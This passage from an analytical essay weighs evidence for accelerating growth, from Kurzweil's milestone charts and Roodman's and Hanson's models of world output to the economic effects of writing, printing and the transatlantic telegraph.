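On logarithmic axes, these points form an exactly straight line. The apparent rate is 2 divided by the years before the present, which is Korotayev's equation with C = 2, β = 1 and a singular date on the day she wrote the list. Yet the true rate never changed, and she could have written the same list even if it had halved over the period. This line requires only that her gaps grow in proportion to age. If they grow as some other power of age, the line is still straight but has a different slope.

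The real lists show signs of this. One of Modis's milestones combines invertebrates, vertebrates, land plants, insects, amphibians and reptiles, which Sagan dates to between about 570 and 330 million years ago, a span of 240 million years. Four of Modis's other milestones fall within the last 240 years.

Sagan's own list shows the problem even more clearly. His calendar compresses the history of the universe into one year, so a day represents about 41 million years and a second about 475 years. His events come roughly once per calendar day between 620 and 41 million years ago, and roughly once per calendar second over the last 5,000 years. Nearly all the acceleration falls between these two periods, as the calendar's units shrink from days to seconds. Modis noticed this and wrote that Sagan seemed to be reporting bucket by bucket.

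The near-perfect R² is less impressive than it looks, because the rate varies more than a hundred-million-fold across Modis's dates. The equation is typically off by about 20%, but over so wide a range, errors of that size barely lower R². Even 27 dates scattered at random along a logarithmic time axis would typically give an R² of about 0.96.

The singular date also depends on only the latest few entries, because moving it by a century makes no visible difference to the fit for events a million years old. With β rounded to 1, Panov's last gap alone, from 1950 to 1991, gives 1950 + 1.886 × 41 = 2027. Modis's last two gaps give 2003 and 2042.

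The agreement between the lists is therefore ambiguous. Korotayev takes it as evidence of a law, because the lists use different events. But different events should also give the same curve if its shape comes from the way people remember the past. Technology has surely changed faster in the last two centuries than in the Stone Age, but the lists cannot show how much faster, or whether the increase followed a hyperbola.

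### Would the chart always have pointed to now?

The journalist Kevin Drum accepted most of Kurzweil's thesis but complained in *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005) that the chart stopped about 30 years before the present. When he extended the line to the previous month, it implied that major inventions should arrive about a week apart.

Kevin Kelly took the objection further in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. Because the time axis counts back from the present, he argued, the line always heads for a singularity "now". If Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, he would have found the singularity happening in 1800. (Franklin had died ten years earlier, but the argument does not need him.)

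Kelly is only partly right, because the axis does not produce this result by itself. In 1800, Modis's Renaissance milestone was 339 years old, and the Industrial Revolution had come 314 years after it. That gap is almost twice what the straight line predicts. A chart drawn in 1800 from today's list would have bent away from the line near its end, unless its author had added more events from his own time. Kelly's objection therefore holds if writers in every period favour recent events, which historians could check by plotting chronologies printed in 1800 or 1900. If the singular date moves with the year of publication, the acceleration comes largely from how writers choose events.

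Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He argued that a forecaster can extend a straight line only if the time axis is linear, and even then must check that growth will not level off. He added that the charts were meant only to show that evolution and technology had accelerated in the past.

Kurzweil is right that nobody can extend a logarithmic time axis past the present, but this means that the charts cannot help to date the Singularity. His reply then relies on past acceleration, which selective recording would also appear to show. The milestones fail his own test as well. When Korotayev plotted Modis's milestones on an ordinary time scale, they followed a hyperbola and fitted an exponential badly. Kurzweil points instead to a chart of how long people took to adopt telephones, television and other communication technologies,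 which at least measures the same thing each time.

### Counting thousands of innovations

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at the US Naval Air Warfare Center, got the opposite result from a much longer list of about 7,200 events since the end of the Dark Ages, taken from a published history of science and technology. In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), he divided the number of events per year by world population and found that innovation per head peaked in 1873.

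Huebner compared a model of unlimited exponential progress with one in which technology approaches an economic limit, and found that the second fitted better. He used it to estimate that technology was at 85% of its limit in 2005, and projected 90% by 2018 and 95% by 2038. These percentages are hard to check because nobody can observe the limit separately from the fitted curve.

He also counted US patents per head. According to Reason (2005), these peaked in 1915 and had halved by 1985, but recovered to 75% of the peak by 1999. A 50% rise in 14 years does not look like the approach to a limit, although changes in patent law and business practice can also affect the rate.

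Reason called Huebner's list of innovations subjective. Arthur Magazine's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005) contrasted Huebner's result with rapid progress in genome sequencing and telecommunications. The two can be consistent, because a chronology may record a thousandfold improvement in sequencing as a single event, or omit it. Editors may also need decades to recognise which discoveries matter, which would make recent innovations look rarer than they are.

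The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* defends the count against the criticism that it reflects the judgement of one pair of editors, citing a correlation of 0.85 with an index based on Isaac Asimov's chronology of science. The correlation makes that explanation less likely, but different editors can be equally slow to recognise recent work.

The same post points out that a growing population can offset a decline per head. World population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005, so even if the rate per head had halved, total innovations per year would have more than doubled. Huebner's result is compatible with continued technical progress. His result resembles the economists' finding that the same rate of progress takes more and more researchers.

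### A rule fixed in advance

A fair test would need a rule for choosing events, set before anyone looks at the dates. The rule would have to define an event as a measurable change of the same size in every period, such as a doubling of energy use per head or a halving of the time a message takes to travel a given distance. "Important" is too loose a criterion, because people can judge recent events by a different standard from distant ones.

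The compiler would also have to search every period in the same way. The chart of inventions per head in *Inventive processes in nature* doesn't meet this condition. Its first seven points come from a timeline of historic inventions, and its last two come from patent counts, assuming that 2% of patent applications lead to real use. Any jump between the two sets of points could come from the change of method.

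Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, come closer to selecting innovations by a fixed rule. They collected innovations from Wikipedia articles and used language models to record the date and place of each, which largely removes the researchers' own taste. But the method cannot recover inventions that left no record, and Wikipedia's contributors may write more about recent centuries.

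Comparing independent lists would give an estimate of how many events they miss. Suppose two compilers each name 50 events from the same century. If 25 appear on both lists, each compiler found half of the other's events. This suggests that each found about half of all the events, so the total is around 100. If only five appear on both, the estimate is around 500. A compiler could make this estimate for each century and correct the counts before looking for acceleration.

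The method gives only a rough estimate because it assumes that the compilers chose independently and were equally likely to pick any event. For Modis and Panov, about seven loose matches among their 27 and 20 milestones imply a pool of around 80 candidates, and the one close match implies 540. Either way, each man left out most of the events he could have chosen. A rule based on doublings would remove that choice, but it needs a continuous measurement of some quantity, and anyone who has that measurement can fit a growth curve to it without making a list.

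## World population and output over thousands of years

Estimates of world population and gross world product go back to the Stone Age. Unlike any list of milestones, each series measures a single quantity throughout. Both quantities have grown faster than exponentially. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas its earliest doublings probably took thousands of years.

Researchers disagree about how world economic growth has accelerated. Some fit a single curve on which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, so another large acceleration would continue an old trend. Others see a few long periods of steady growth separated by rare jumps, so the next acceleration would be a sudden break from the current trend.

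### An infinite population in November 2026

In a 1960 article in *Science*, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve to 2,000 years of population estimates. The curve went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, which they called doomsday.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, explains their reasoning. If people multiply without affecting one another, two million people grow at the same percentage rate as one million, and growth is exponential. But people do affect one another. They compete for food, which slows a larger population down, and they copy each other's inventions, which speeds it up. Von Foerster and his colleagues allowed for both effects:

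dP/dt = s·P^(1+B)

Here P is population. B is negative if competition matters more and positive if copying does, and a positive B gives the hyperbola of the first section. The fitted value of B was close to 1, which makes population inversely proportional to the time left before doomsday. In 1960, with 67 years to go, there were about 3 billion people. By 1993, half that time had passed, and the curve gave 6 billion, while the actual population was about 5.5 billion. In late 2019, with seven years left, the curve gave nearly 29 billion, but the actual population was 7.8 billion.

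The curve therefore fit the data fairly well for three decades after publication and then failed completely. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, according to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a less technical account of the same research. The United Nations projected in 2024 that world population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then slowly decline.

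### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for the curve in 1993. Any number of people can use the same idea, so a discovery can benefit everybody, and a larger population makes more discoveries. For most of history people lived close to subsistence, and better farming methods led to population growth instead of higher incomes. The larger population then made more discoveries, which allowed it to grow further.

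If the land can feed a population proportional to the level of technology, and each person raises that level by the same tiny percentage every year, then technology grows at a percentage rate proportional to population. Population keeps pace with technology, so its growth rate is also proportional to its size. This makes B equal to 1 and produces the hyperbola.

Kremer tested whether larger populations grow faster, using population estimates from a million years ago to 1960. Roodman reports Kremer's estimate of B, the scale effect, as 1.22, with a standard error of 0.112. At that value, each doubling of the population multiplies its growth rate by 2.3.

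The mechanism works only as long as extra output leads to extra people. Extra output no longer has this effect, though more people may still produce more ideas. From the late nineteenth century, families in the richer countries had fewer children even as incomes rose, and most of the world later followed. Demographers call this the demographic transition. According to UN figures that Roodman cites, women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. One leading explanation, from the economist Oded Galor, is that new technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each.

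### Roodman's stochastic model

Population is a poor measure of the world's capacity for invention once incomes rise, so Roodman used world output instead. He finished his paper in June 2020, while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and posted it as a preprint in May 2026.

Roodman's series multiplies population by income per person. Most of the population figures before 1900 come from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. The incomes come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, whose estimates cover the years 1, 1000 and 1500, and shorter intervals after that. For 10,000 BC, Roodman assumes 4 million people on $400 a year each in 1990 prices, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. That gives a total output of $1.6 billion, compared with $73.6 trillion in 2019. Between Maddison's early dates, Roodman assumes that income rose in step with population. The main series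 has only 36 figures, and those before 1500 are essentially population estimates multiplied by an income that hardly changes.

Earlier researchers had fitted smooth curves, with random errors added afterwards. But a plague also changes the level from which all later growth starts. Roodman therefore put chance into the growth process itself:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

Y is world output. The term with s is von Foerster's feedback, in which people reinvest output in the sources of further output. The term with δ is a steady decline, for example when knowledge is lost. In the last term, dW is a small random push at every instant, and σ sets its strength.

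He chose this form of randomness because it makes the equation solvable. If X = 1/Y^B, then X follows an equation that financial economists use for interest rates, which has exact formulas for the probability of each outcome. Output becomes infinite when X reaches zero. But B also determines how the size of the random shocks changes as the economy grows, and real shocks may not have followed that rule. In tests on simulated histories, his estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for Kremer's method.

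Roodman estimates B at 0.55 from the real data, with a standard error of 0.05. A doubling of world output therefore raises its growth rate by about 46%. This feedback is much weaker than Kremer's, but in Roodman's model any B above zero leads to infinite output in a finite time. Starting from output in 2019, the median year of explosion is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The model puts the probability that output never explodes at about 10^−69.

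The estimates vary with the data he includes.

| Data | Scale effect B | Median year of explosion |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BC, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with early output lowered by up to 63% | 0.49 | 2050 |
| The same, with early output raised by up to 172% | 0.62 | 2043 |
| The same, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| From 1,000,000 BC, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
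| From 1,000,000 BC, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |

Errors in the early figures seem to matter little, but Roodman's check moves them all in the same direction. It doesn't test what happens if one ancient figure is too high and the next too low, which could create or hide an acceleration. The row ending in 2000 is more troubling. Adding 19 more years of data moved the median date of the explosion 16 years later, so it was only three years closer than before.

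The 10^−69 probability of escaping an explosion assumes that the equation is correct. The same probability calculated from the start of the record varies greatly with the data used. The preferred fit, applied from 10,000 BC, makes an explosion practically certain, with a median date of 1527. When Roodman starts the series a million years ago and uses annual figures after 1950, the chance at the outset that output never explodes is 97.8%. That series starts at $50 million a year, and on those estimates, leaving chance aside, feedback outweighs losses only once output exceeds roughly $77 million, enough to support about 190,000 people at subsistence.

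### Where the curve misses

On a chart with suitable logarithmic scales, the whole series lies close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small deviations from it. Roodman tested whether they were as ordinary as they look. For each date, he fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated thousands of continuations, and checked where the actual figure fell among them.

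Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations that started from 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model by then included data from the start of the surge. All four figures since 1990 were low. If the equation were right, high and low results would be scattered at random. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier record implied.

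The equation does much worse with output per person, for which the typical simulated history exploded by 6600 BC. Incomes stayed nearly flat for so long and then rose so suddenly that one smooth feedback cannot easily reproduce both periods.

The estimate of B also conflicts with modern evidence on research. Under some simplifying assumptions, Roodman converts it into a figure for how past discoveries affect later ones, which implies returns to research of about 1.25 in the terms used earlier for economic growth models. His reworking of Bloom and colleagues' data for the United States from 1930 to 2015 gives only 0.25. Ideas may have become harder to find. Alternatively, the long record may mix the feedback with changes that happened only once, such as the spread of schooling and of full-time research, in which case 0.55 is too high to project forward.

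### Infinity as a sign of instability

Roodman does not expect output to become infinite. The time new inventions take to spread is enough to prevent it, and the Earth receives only a limited flow of usable energy. He takes the result as evidence that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

Roodman's reasons are partly theoretical. Textbook growth models produce steady growth because they assume that technology and population grow at fixed rates, regardless of output. Roodman removed that assumption and let output affect labour, capital, skills and technology. In his simulations, such an economy either grew explosively or declined. One nearly stagnated for a long time, then accelerated and exploded around 1800. Another, which started with 0.3% smaller stocks of everything except people, declined for ever.

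Roodman then added natural resources, which production depletes and which renew slowly. Output took off as before, but resources collapsed and output fell to zero. Adding one realistic term can therefore turn an equation that predicts infinite output into one that predicts a crash. He considers AI the most plausible cause of another explosion in output, but also lists it, along with environmental damage and pandemics, among the possible causes of collapse.

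This interpretation is easier to defend than the date, but much vaguer, because "unstable" could mean a boom, a crash or a mixture of the two. The theory behind it also depends on the assumption that output still feeds back into population.

Tom Davidson, who studied the model for his own report on explosive growth, objects to this assumption. He would trust the model's projections if something such as AI workers restored the link that the demographic transition broke. But the model can't predict when such AI will arrive, because its forecast assumes the link still holds. This objection would apply even if the historical data were exact.

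Davidson also found that the forecast starts from too high a growth rate. A simple hyperbola with B at 0.55 and 27 years left in 2020 implies growth of about 6.7% that year, and the full model gives 7%. World output had grown by about 3.5% a year over the previous two decades, and the richest economies by about 2%. The model's median date for growth of 30% a year is 2043. When Davidson changed the starting rate to 3.5%, that date moved to about 2075, and with a starting rate of 2% it moved to 2110 or later. He warns that these versions may overcorrect if recent growth has been unusually slow, but he gives them more weight than the original.

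### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, whose growth modes have already served as an example of discontinuous transitions, fits the same history without any feedback from size to growth. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, adds up several exponentials:

Y = c₁·e^(g₁t) + c₂·e^(g₂t) + c₃·e^(g₃t) + …

Each term grows at its own constant rate g from its own starting size c. At first the slowest-growing term is by far the largest, so the whole economy grows at about that term's rate. A faster-growing term is present from the beginning but is too small to have much effect. Eventually it overtakes the slower one, and total growth rises to the faster rate. Farming villages, for example, grew for millennia among far more numerous hunters before farmers made up most of humanity.

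Hanson used 54 figures going back to two million BC, adapted from a series by the economist Brad De Long. Four exponentials fitted them with an average error of 1.8%, while the best hyperbola had an average error of 10% and went to infinity in 2004. This comparison favours the exponentials, because four of them have eight adjustable numbers and von Foerster's hyperbola has three.

One of the four terms, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no recognisable era and seemed only to smooth the transition to industry. Hanson therefore replaced the plain sum with a formula that lets each transition be sharp or gradual:

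combined output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the old and new modes. When a = 1, the formula is a plain sum. A larger a makes the switch between modes more abrupt, and a value near zero makes it more gradual. With this formula, three modes were enough.

| Mode | Doubling time | Begins to dominate | Transition value a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting (foraging) | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | none |
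| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 0.094 |

Farming replaced hunting fairly abruptly, because both needed the same land and labour. Industry grew alongside farming, and each improved the other.

Hanson tested the method by fitting it only to data up to 1900. The plain sum of four exponentials then predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the three-mode version predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. This is a good result for the plain sum, since few people in 1900 could have expected that much growth.

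The three-mode version, which Hanson prefers, has matched the data less well since he published it. Its industrial mode has a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of over 11% a year, and in his model the world was about halfway through a slow approach to that rate. His parameters imply that output should have nearly tripled between 2000 and 2020, but it took 19 years to double. The industrial mode's true doubling time is therefore probably longer than 6.3 years, or the mode is already weakening.

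### Projecting the next mode

Hanson predicts a further mode by assuming that growth will speed up by about as much as in earlier transitions, after output has doubled about as many times as it did under an earlier mode. The doubling time halved 7.9 times in the move from hunting to farming and 7.2 times in the move to industry. As a third case, he uses fossil evidence suggesting that the largest animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years. The doubling time halved 7.3 times between that growth and the growth of human hunters.

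Halving 6.3 years that many times gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In one of Hanson's illustrations, the new mode becomes noticeable in 2041, and within six years the economy grows by a larger factor than it did in the previous two million years.

Hanson notes that the three figures agree closely, but two of them come from the only transitions in human output anyone has observed, and the third measures brain size. The figures also depend on the form of the model. The plain sum of four exponentials fits almost as well, and with it the same method gives possible doubling times of about 18 days, five weeks, one year and four years. A four-year doubling time would mean growth of about 19% a year, which is below the threshold for explosive growth.

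The timing is even less certain, and Hanson considers his timing estimates less reliable than his growth-rate estimates. If a mode ends once output has doubled as many times as it did under one of the two earlier modes, the three-mode version puts the next transition in 1976 or 1996. The brain comparison gives 2072. A different way of counting doublings gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

He suggests that modes might exist because a faster way of growing may need a minimum size, density or level of technology, so nobody can adopt it earlier. This would explain why output grew for so long before each jump, but it isn't evidence that another, faster mode will follow.

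### Garfinkel's critique of the early data

Both approaches depend on figures that nobody recorded at the time. Garfinkel (2020) examined their sources in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier.

Garfinkel tested the claim that the economy's growth rate rose in proportion to its size from the start of farming until the twentieth century. Using the standard population figures up to 1700, he estimated B at between −0.2 and 0.5. This range includes zero, the value for steady exponential growth, so the pre-industrial data are consistent with a steady exponential. He also reviewed archaeological studies that infer past populations from the number of radiocarbon-dated finds. These studies tend to show a regional surge in population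 when intensive farming began, but no clear long-run acceleration.

He therefore thinks that the Industrial Revolution may have been a one-off change. Before it, most people farmed, and energy came mainly from plants and muscle. Few people could read, and hardly anyone did organised research. He finds it plausible that removing several such obstacles within a few centuries raised the growth rate once, as reforms have done more recently in some poor countries. He suspects that growth before then was irregular, with a rough upper limit in each era.

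The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too uncertain to use. He calculated that if population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same rate would imply 13,000-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years. That is far more than anyone believes, so growth must have accelerated. But if population only doubled between the years 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a factor of 100, which is quite plausible. A moderate error in the estimate of the Roman-era population could therefore remove the evidence that growth accelerated before industrialisation.

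Christiano still prefers continuous acceleration, for three reasons. A model with three separate exponentials has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. Growth did accelerate after 1500, the period with the best records. And if several independent obstacles disappeared at different times, the result would look smooth, so Garfinkel has to explain why they disappeared together. Garfinkel answers that growth would also appear to accelerate during a transition lasting a few centuries. He adds that maize and potatoes from the Americas boosted population after 1500, and that such a boost may never recur.

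Garfinkel's estimate of B is strong evidence against Kremer's value of 1.22, but much weaker evidence against Roodman's value for population, which is about 0.5 and at the edge of Garfinkel's range. Since any B above zero leads to infinity, the early data are not enough to distinguish a steady exponential from a slow hyperbola. Roodman's test of the nineteenth century found a jump that smooth acceleration did not predict, which gives Garfinkel some support. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, a later comment on the debate, calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth.

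If Garfinkel is right about the past and the industrial revolution was a one-off, there is one less reason to expect another rapid acceleration, but one could still happen. Hanson also sees separate jumps in past growth, yet he forecasts faster growth over the next two decades than Roodman's model does. Christiano concludes "maybe, maybe not" from the historical record and looks to current technology for a more definite answer.

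### Information technology in the long record

Neither model includes information technology as a variable. In Roodman's equation, growth depends only on total output and chance, so a billion dollars' worth of computers has the same effect as a billion dollars' worth of wheat. In Hanson's, growth depends on the date and a few fitted constants. Both would therefore give the same forecasts for a world without information technology, if it had the same history of output.

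The long record therefore cannot show whether faster progress in computing speeds up everything else, but it is relevant to two other parts of Kurzweil's argument. It shows that the growth rate of the whole economy can rise enormously, so growth in the United States need not stay at the steady 2% a year of the past 150 years. It also provides two baselines for judging whether a future acceleration would be a break from past growth. Growth of 30% a year by the 2040s would roughly follow Roodman's curve but depart sharply from growth since 1950.

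Hanson suggests how a technology could start a new mode. Around 1750, the number of scientific journals was already doubling about every 15 years, while world output took about a century to double. He thinks journals may have been an early sign of the industrial mode, and points to computer hardware, which doubled every one to two years, as a possible sign of the next. But he observes that a fast-growing activity almost always slows down as it reaches the limits of the economy around it, and that the economy only very rarely speeds up to match.

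In Christiano's version of this process, if the automated part of the economy doubles every one to two years, it adds at least five percentage points to annual growth by the time it makes up a tenth of output. A year or two later it adds ten. Before then, its effect on world output is easy to miss. Half a century of Moore's law had produced no visible acceleration in growth by 2019. Computing may still have been too small a part of the economy, or it may never transform the rest. To tell which, economists would have to measure how much work computers take over from people and check whether the proceeds pay for more such computers.

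## What writing, printing and the telegraph did

Writing, the printing press and the telegraph also made information much easier to store, copy or send, and their effects have had far longer to appear than those of computers. Researchers can test these effects by comparing places that had the technology with places that did not, which is impossible with the single record of world output.

### Writing and the size of states

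The Seshat databank records the population, government, writing and other features of several hundred past societies, century by century. In *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, Shin, Price and colleagues (2020) used it to study 285 polities (political units of any size, from village societies to empires) in 30 regions, from the Neolithic to just before each region industrialised. They described each polity with nine measures. Four concern size: population, territory, the population of the capital and the number of levels in the hierarchy. Three concern how the polity handled information and exchange: writing, the kinds of text in use and money. The other two, government and infrastructure, are mixed measures.

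The nine measures mostly rise together, so a single weighted sum of them, in effect a score for overall complexity, accounts for 77% of the variation between polities. Shin and colleagues studied the next most informative weighted sum, which accounts for another 6%. It gives positive weights to writing, money and texts and negative weights to territory and population, so it rises when record-keeping improves faster than size and falls when size grows faster.

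As complexity increased, the average second score fell, rose and fell again. It would have stayed level if the two had kept pace throughout.

| Complexity score | What grows faster | Polities near the upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Below −2.5 | Size | Upper Egypt about 3600 BC, Iceland about AD 1000 |
| −2.5 to −0.5 | Writing, texts and money | Susiana (in Iran) about 3000 BC, Upper Egypt about 2100 BC |
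| Above −0.5 | Size again | None |

Shin and colleagues call the first turning point the Scale Threshold and the second the Information Threshold. They suggest that a society first grows too large to run without better records, then develops them, and can then grow further. Kohler, Bird and Wolpert went further in *Social Scale and Collective Computation*, proposing that growth beyond the second threshold is more or less unlimited, though *Development of writing may have uncorked bottleneck in 'collective computation'* (2022) reports that they consider the model tentative.

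Growth in size comes first in this sequence, which is a problem for the view that information technology was the original driver. Shin and colleagues think we should ask why the indigenous societies of North America did not grow large enough for writing to be useful, rather than why they did not invent it. They suspect that the lack of animals able to carry people or heavy loads held these societies back. Of the six American regions in their sample, only Cuzco under the Inca crossed the Information Threshold. The Inca kept records on knotted cords called quipus and scored very low for record-keeping, so a large empire was possible without writing. The sample leaves out the Maya and the Aztecs, who would have made a better test.

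Statistical evidence also suggests that the state's needs came before the technology. *State formation across cultures and the role of grain, intensive agriculture, taxation and writing* (2025) compares cultures around the world and finds that writing was more likely to emerge in societies that already raised taxes, which fits the idea that officials adopted it to keep tax records. The causal interpretation depends on the model's assumptions, and some of the samples are small.

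### How far to trust the thresholds

Shin and colleagues found the thresholds mainly by inspecting charts, not by a formal test. Their data also have a resolution of a century, which is often too coarse to show which change came first. In the Kansai region of Japan, the complexity score rose from −0.57 in AD 400 to 1.64 in AD 600. In that time the dominant clan expanded its territory, a bureaucracy developed and a Chinese-style script arrived, and any of the three could have come first.

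The last stage may only reflect a limit in how writing and money are measured. If a measure of either has a top grade, a polity that reaches it can show further growth only in size, whether or not its records helped it to grow. Shin and colleagues recognise that such ceilings could explain why large states look so alike in the data. They checked whether ceilings explain the crowding of polities at high complexity scores, and concluded that they probably do not. But that check does not rule out a ceiling on the record-keeping measures alone, which would be enough to produce the last stage.

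Missing data in Seshat have already caused one serious failure. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, recount how a 2019 article in *Nature* used the databank to argue that complex societies arose before belief in moralising gods. Critics then showed that most of the relevant entries were missing and that the researchers had counted them as evidence that the belief was absent. Using only the observed entries reversed the result, and the article was retracted in 2021. Shin and colleagues used a sounder method, filling gaps with a range of plausible values. Still, archaeologists know much less about societies that left no writing, so the data are weakest for the societies needed to judge what writing changed.

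Reanalysing the same databank cannot remove this problem. *The two types of society* applies a different statistical method to the same 51 underlying variables and largely reproduces earlier findings, including that societies fall into two large clusters. Shin and colleagues had also found two clusters, but concluded that the clustering was probably an artefact of how the data were assembled.

Warfare is one rival explanation for the growth of states, and *What drove the rise of civilizations?* (Spinney, 2025) reports on decades of research that point to it. A comparison within one region would at least avoid mixing Iceland with Egypt. *Writing and the State* (Benati, Carugati and Leon-Ablan, 2024) compares 32 polities in Mesopotamia between 3500 and 2900 BC, and describes the invention of writing as "surprisingly ill understood".

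Even if the thresholds are real, they concern the size of political units. An empire can double its territory by conquest while the world's output stays the same. In Hanson's fit to world output, the faster growth of the farming era was already dominant by about 4900 BC, well over a thousand years before the first known writing.

### Cities with and without a printing press

Printing left much better records. Johannes Gutenberg set up the first European press with movable type in Mainz around 1450, and by 1500 printers had set up presses in about 200 cities. The price of books fell by two-thirds over those 50 years.

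Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, asked whether cities with early presses did better afterwards. Nobody has income figures for most cities of the time, so he used population. Deaths outnumbered births in towns then, so a city grew only if it attracted migrants, usually because trade was going well.

One study compared 495 cities, allowing for differences in size, location, institutions, universities and status as a capital. Between 1500 and 1600, cities that had adopted printing before 1500 grew by 0.19 log points more than the others, or about 21%. They had no significant advantage in the previous century, when most of them had no press for most of the period. Being a national capital was associated with a gain about five times as large as the gain associated with printing.

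Printers may still have chosen cities that were about to prosper. To deal with this, Dittmar used a city's distance from Mainz as an instrument, meaning something that affects whether the city gets a press but has no other effect on its growth. Casting metal type was a trade secret that spread with the early printers, nearly all of them Germans and many trained in Mainz, so cities near Mainz tended to get presses first.

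Dittmar estimates that a city twice as far from Mainz as another was about 4 percentage points less likely to have an early press and grew about 2% less in the following century. If distance affected growth only through printing, the 4-point difference in the chance of having a press caused the 2% difference in growth, and the effect of having a press was roughly 25 times as large. Using unrounded figures, Dittmar gets 0.58 log points, or 78% more growth over the century.

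This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval running from about 1% extra growth to a tripling. Dittmar supports it by showing that distances from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg do not give a significant effect. He also reports that distance from Mainz had no significant relationship with growth between 1400 and 1500. But the estimate for that century is larger than the one for 1500–1600, and is insignificant only because it is imprecise. In an earlier version of his paper, which compared cities within the same country, the estimate had the opposite sign and was also imprecise. So the instrument makes it less likely that printers simply chose cities that were already going to grow, but it doesn't rule out some older advantage of being near the Rhine.

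### Why the gain stayed local

Most of the benefit went to ports. In a smaller sample of cities with records for every century, ports with an early press grew about four times as much as ports without one between 1500 and 1600, while inland cities with a press had only a small and statistically insignificant advantage. There were just 16 such ports, so the exact ratio means little, but the pattern fits the mechanism Dittmar proposes. From the 1480s onwards, printers produced hundreds of textbooks and manuals that taught merchants to calculate interest, exchange rates and shares of profit, and the first printed account of double-entry bookkeeping appeared in 1494. These skills were most valuable in cities with long-distance trade.

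Books were heavy and easily damaged by damp, which limited their spread. In the late sixteenth century, carrying them about 360 kilometres added 20% to their price. Cities with presses also attracted scholars, paper mills and translators.

Most of the advantage built up in the first century. Dittmar's estimates of the extra growth since 1500 are 0.19 log points by 1600, 0.26 by 1700 and 0.30 by 1800. The samples differ a little, but together the figures imply about 0.19% of extra growth a year in the first century, 0.07% in the second and 0.04% in the third. Printing seems to have made these cities larger without permanently raising their growth rate.

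National figures for productivity and income show no effect of printing. Gregory Clark, an economic historian whom Dittmar cites, attributes this to the tiny size of the book trade. If books took 0.5% of all spending, a two-thirds fall in their price would give buyers a one-time saving of about a third of 1% of their income, and no estimate of sixteenth-century income is accurate enough for that to show. Dittmar replies that this calculation leaves out the benefits to people who learned from books, which his city comparison is meant to capture.

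City growth is not the same as national growth, however. Dittmar calculates that printing accounted for between 18% and 68% of European city growth in the sixteenth century, on the assumption that presses did not draw people away from other cities. Even if that is right, the migrants came from the countryside, which lost their labour. Printing also helped spread the Reformation and the religious conflict that followed. Many German and Dutch cities with early presses later grew slowly, and Dittmar links this to the wars of the period, above all the Thirty Years War, when the output of German presses fell by about 80%.

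When book prices were falling fastest, they halved about every 32 years, compared with 1.4 years for transistors in Farmer and Lafond's data. After that, printing methods changed little until 1800. Printing is therefore evidence about the effects of one large fall in the cost of information, but not about the effects of repeated thousandfold falls.

### The cable of 1866

The effect of the telegraph is easier to isolate because the transatlantic cable opened on a known day, 28 July 1866. Before then, news crossed the Atlantic by steamship, usually in about ten days. The cable cut the delay to about one day. Four earlier attempts had failed, so merchants could not have planned for the date.

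For *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, Steinwender (2018) collected daily cotton prices in New York and Liverpool from newspapers for the year before and the year after the transatlantic telegraph cable opened. Merchants who bought cotton in New York had to guess its price in Liverpool when the ship arrived, and before the cable they based that guess on old news. After the cable opened, the average price gap between the two cities fell by 35%, the variance of the gap fell by 93%, and average daily exports rose from 460 bales to 632.

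Cotton was getting cheaper on both sides of the Atlantic as the market recovered from the American Civil War, and the gap fell only from 16% to 14% of the New York price. But most shipping charges depended on weight, not value, so the absolute gap is the better measure. The variance also fell by far more than cheaper cotton could explain. Steinwender also checked the cable's effect without comparing one year with the next. Before the cable, the gap varied more when bad weather delayed the mail ships, and when the cable later broke down for a few days, prices in the two markets diverged again.

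She then estimated what the better information was worth. Let g be the price gap left after shipping costs, and let b and c measure how far each extra bale lowers the price in Liverpool and raises it in New York. Merchants should have shipped g/(b + c) more bales to close the gap. The first missing bale loses g in value and the last almost nothing, an average of g/2, so

loss = g² / (2(b + c))

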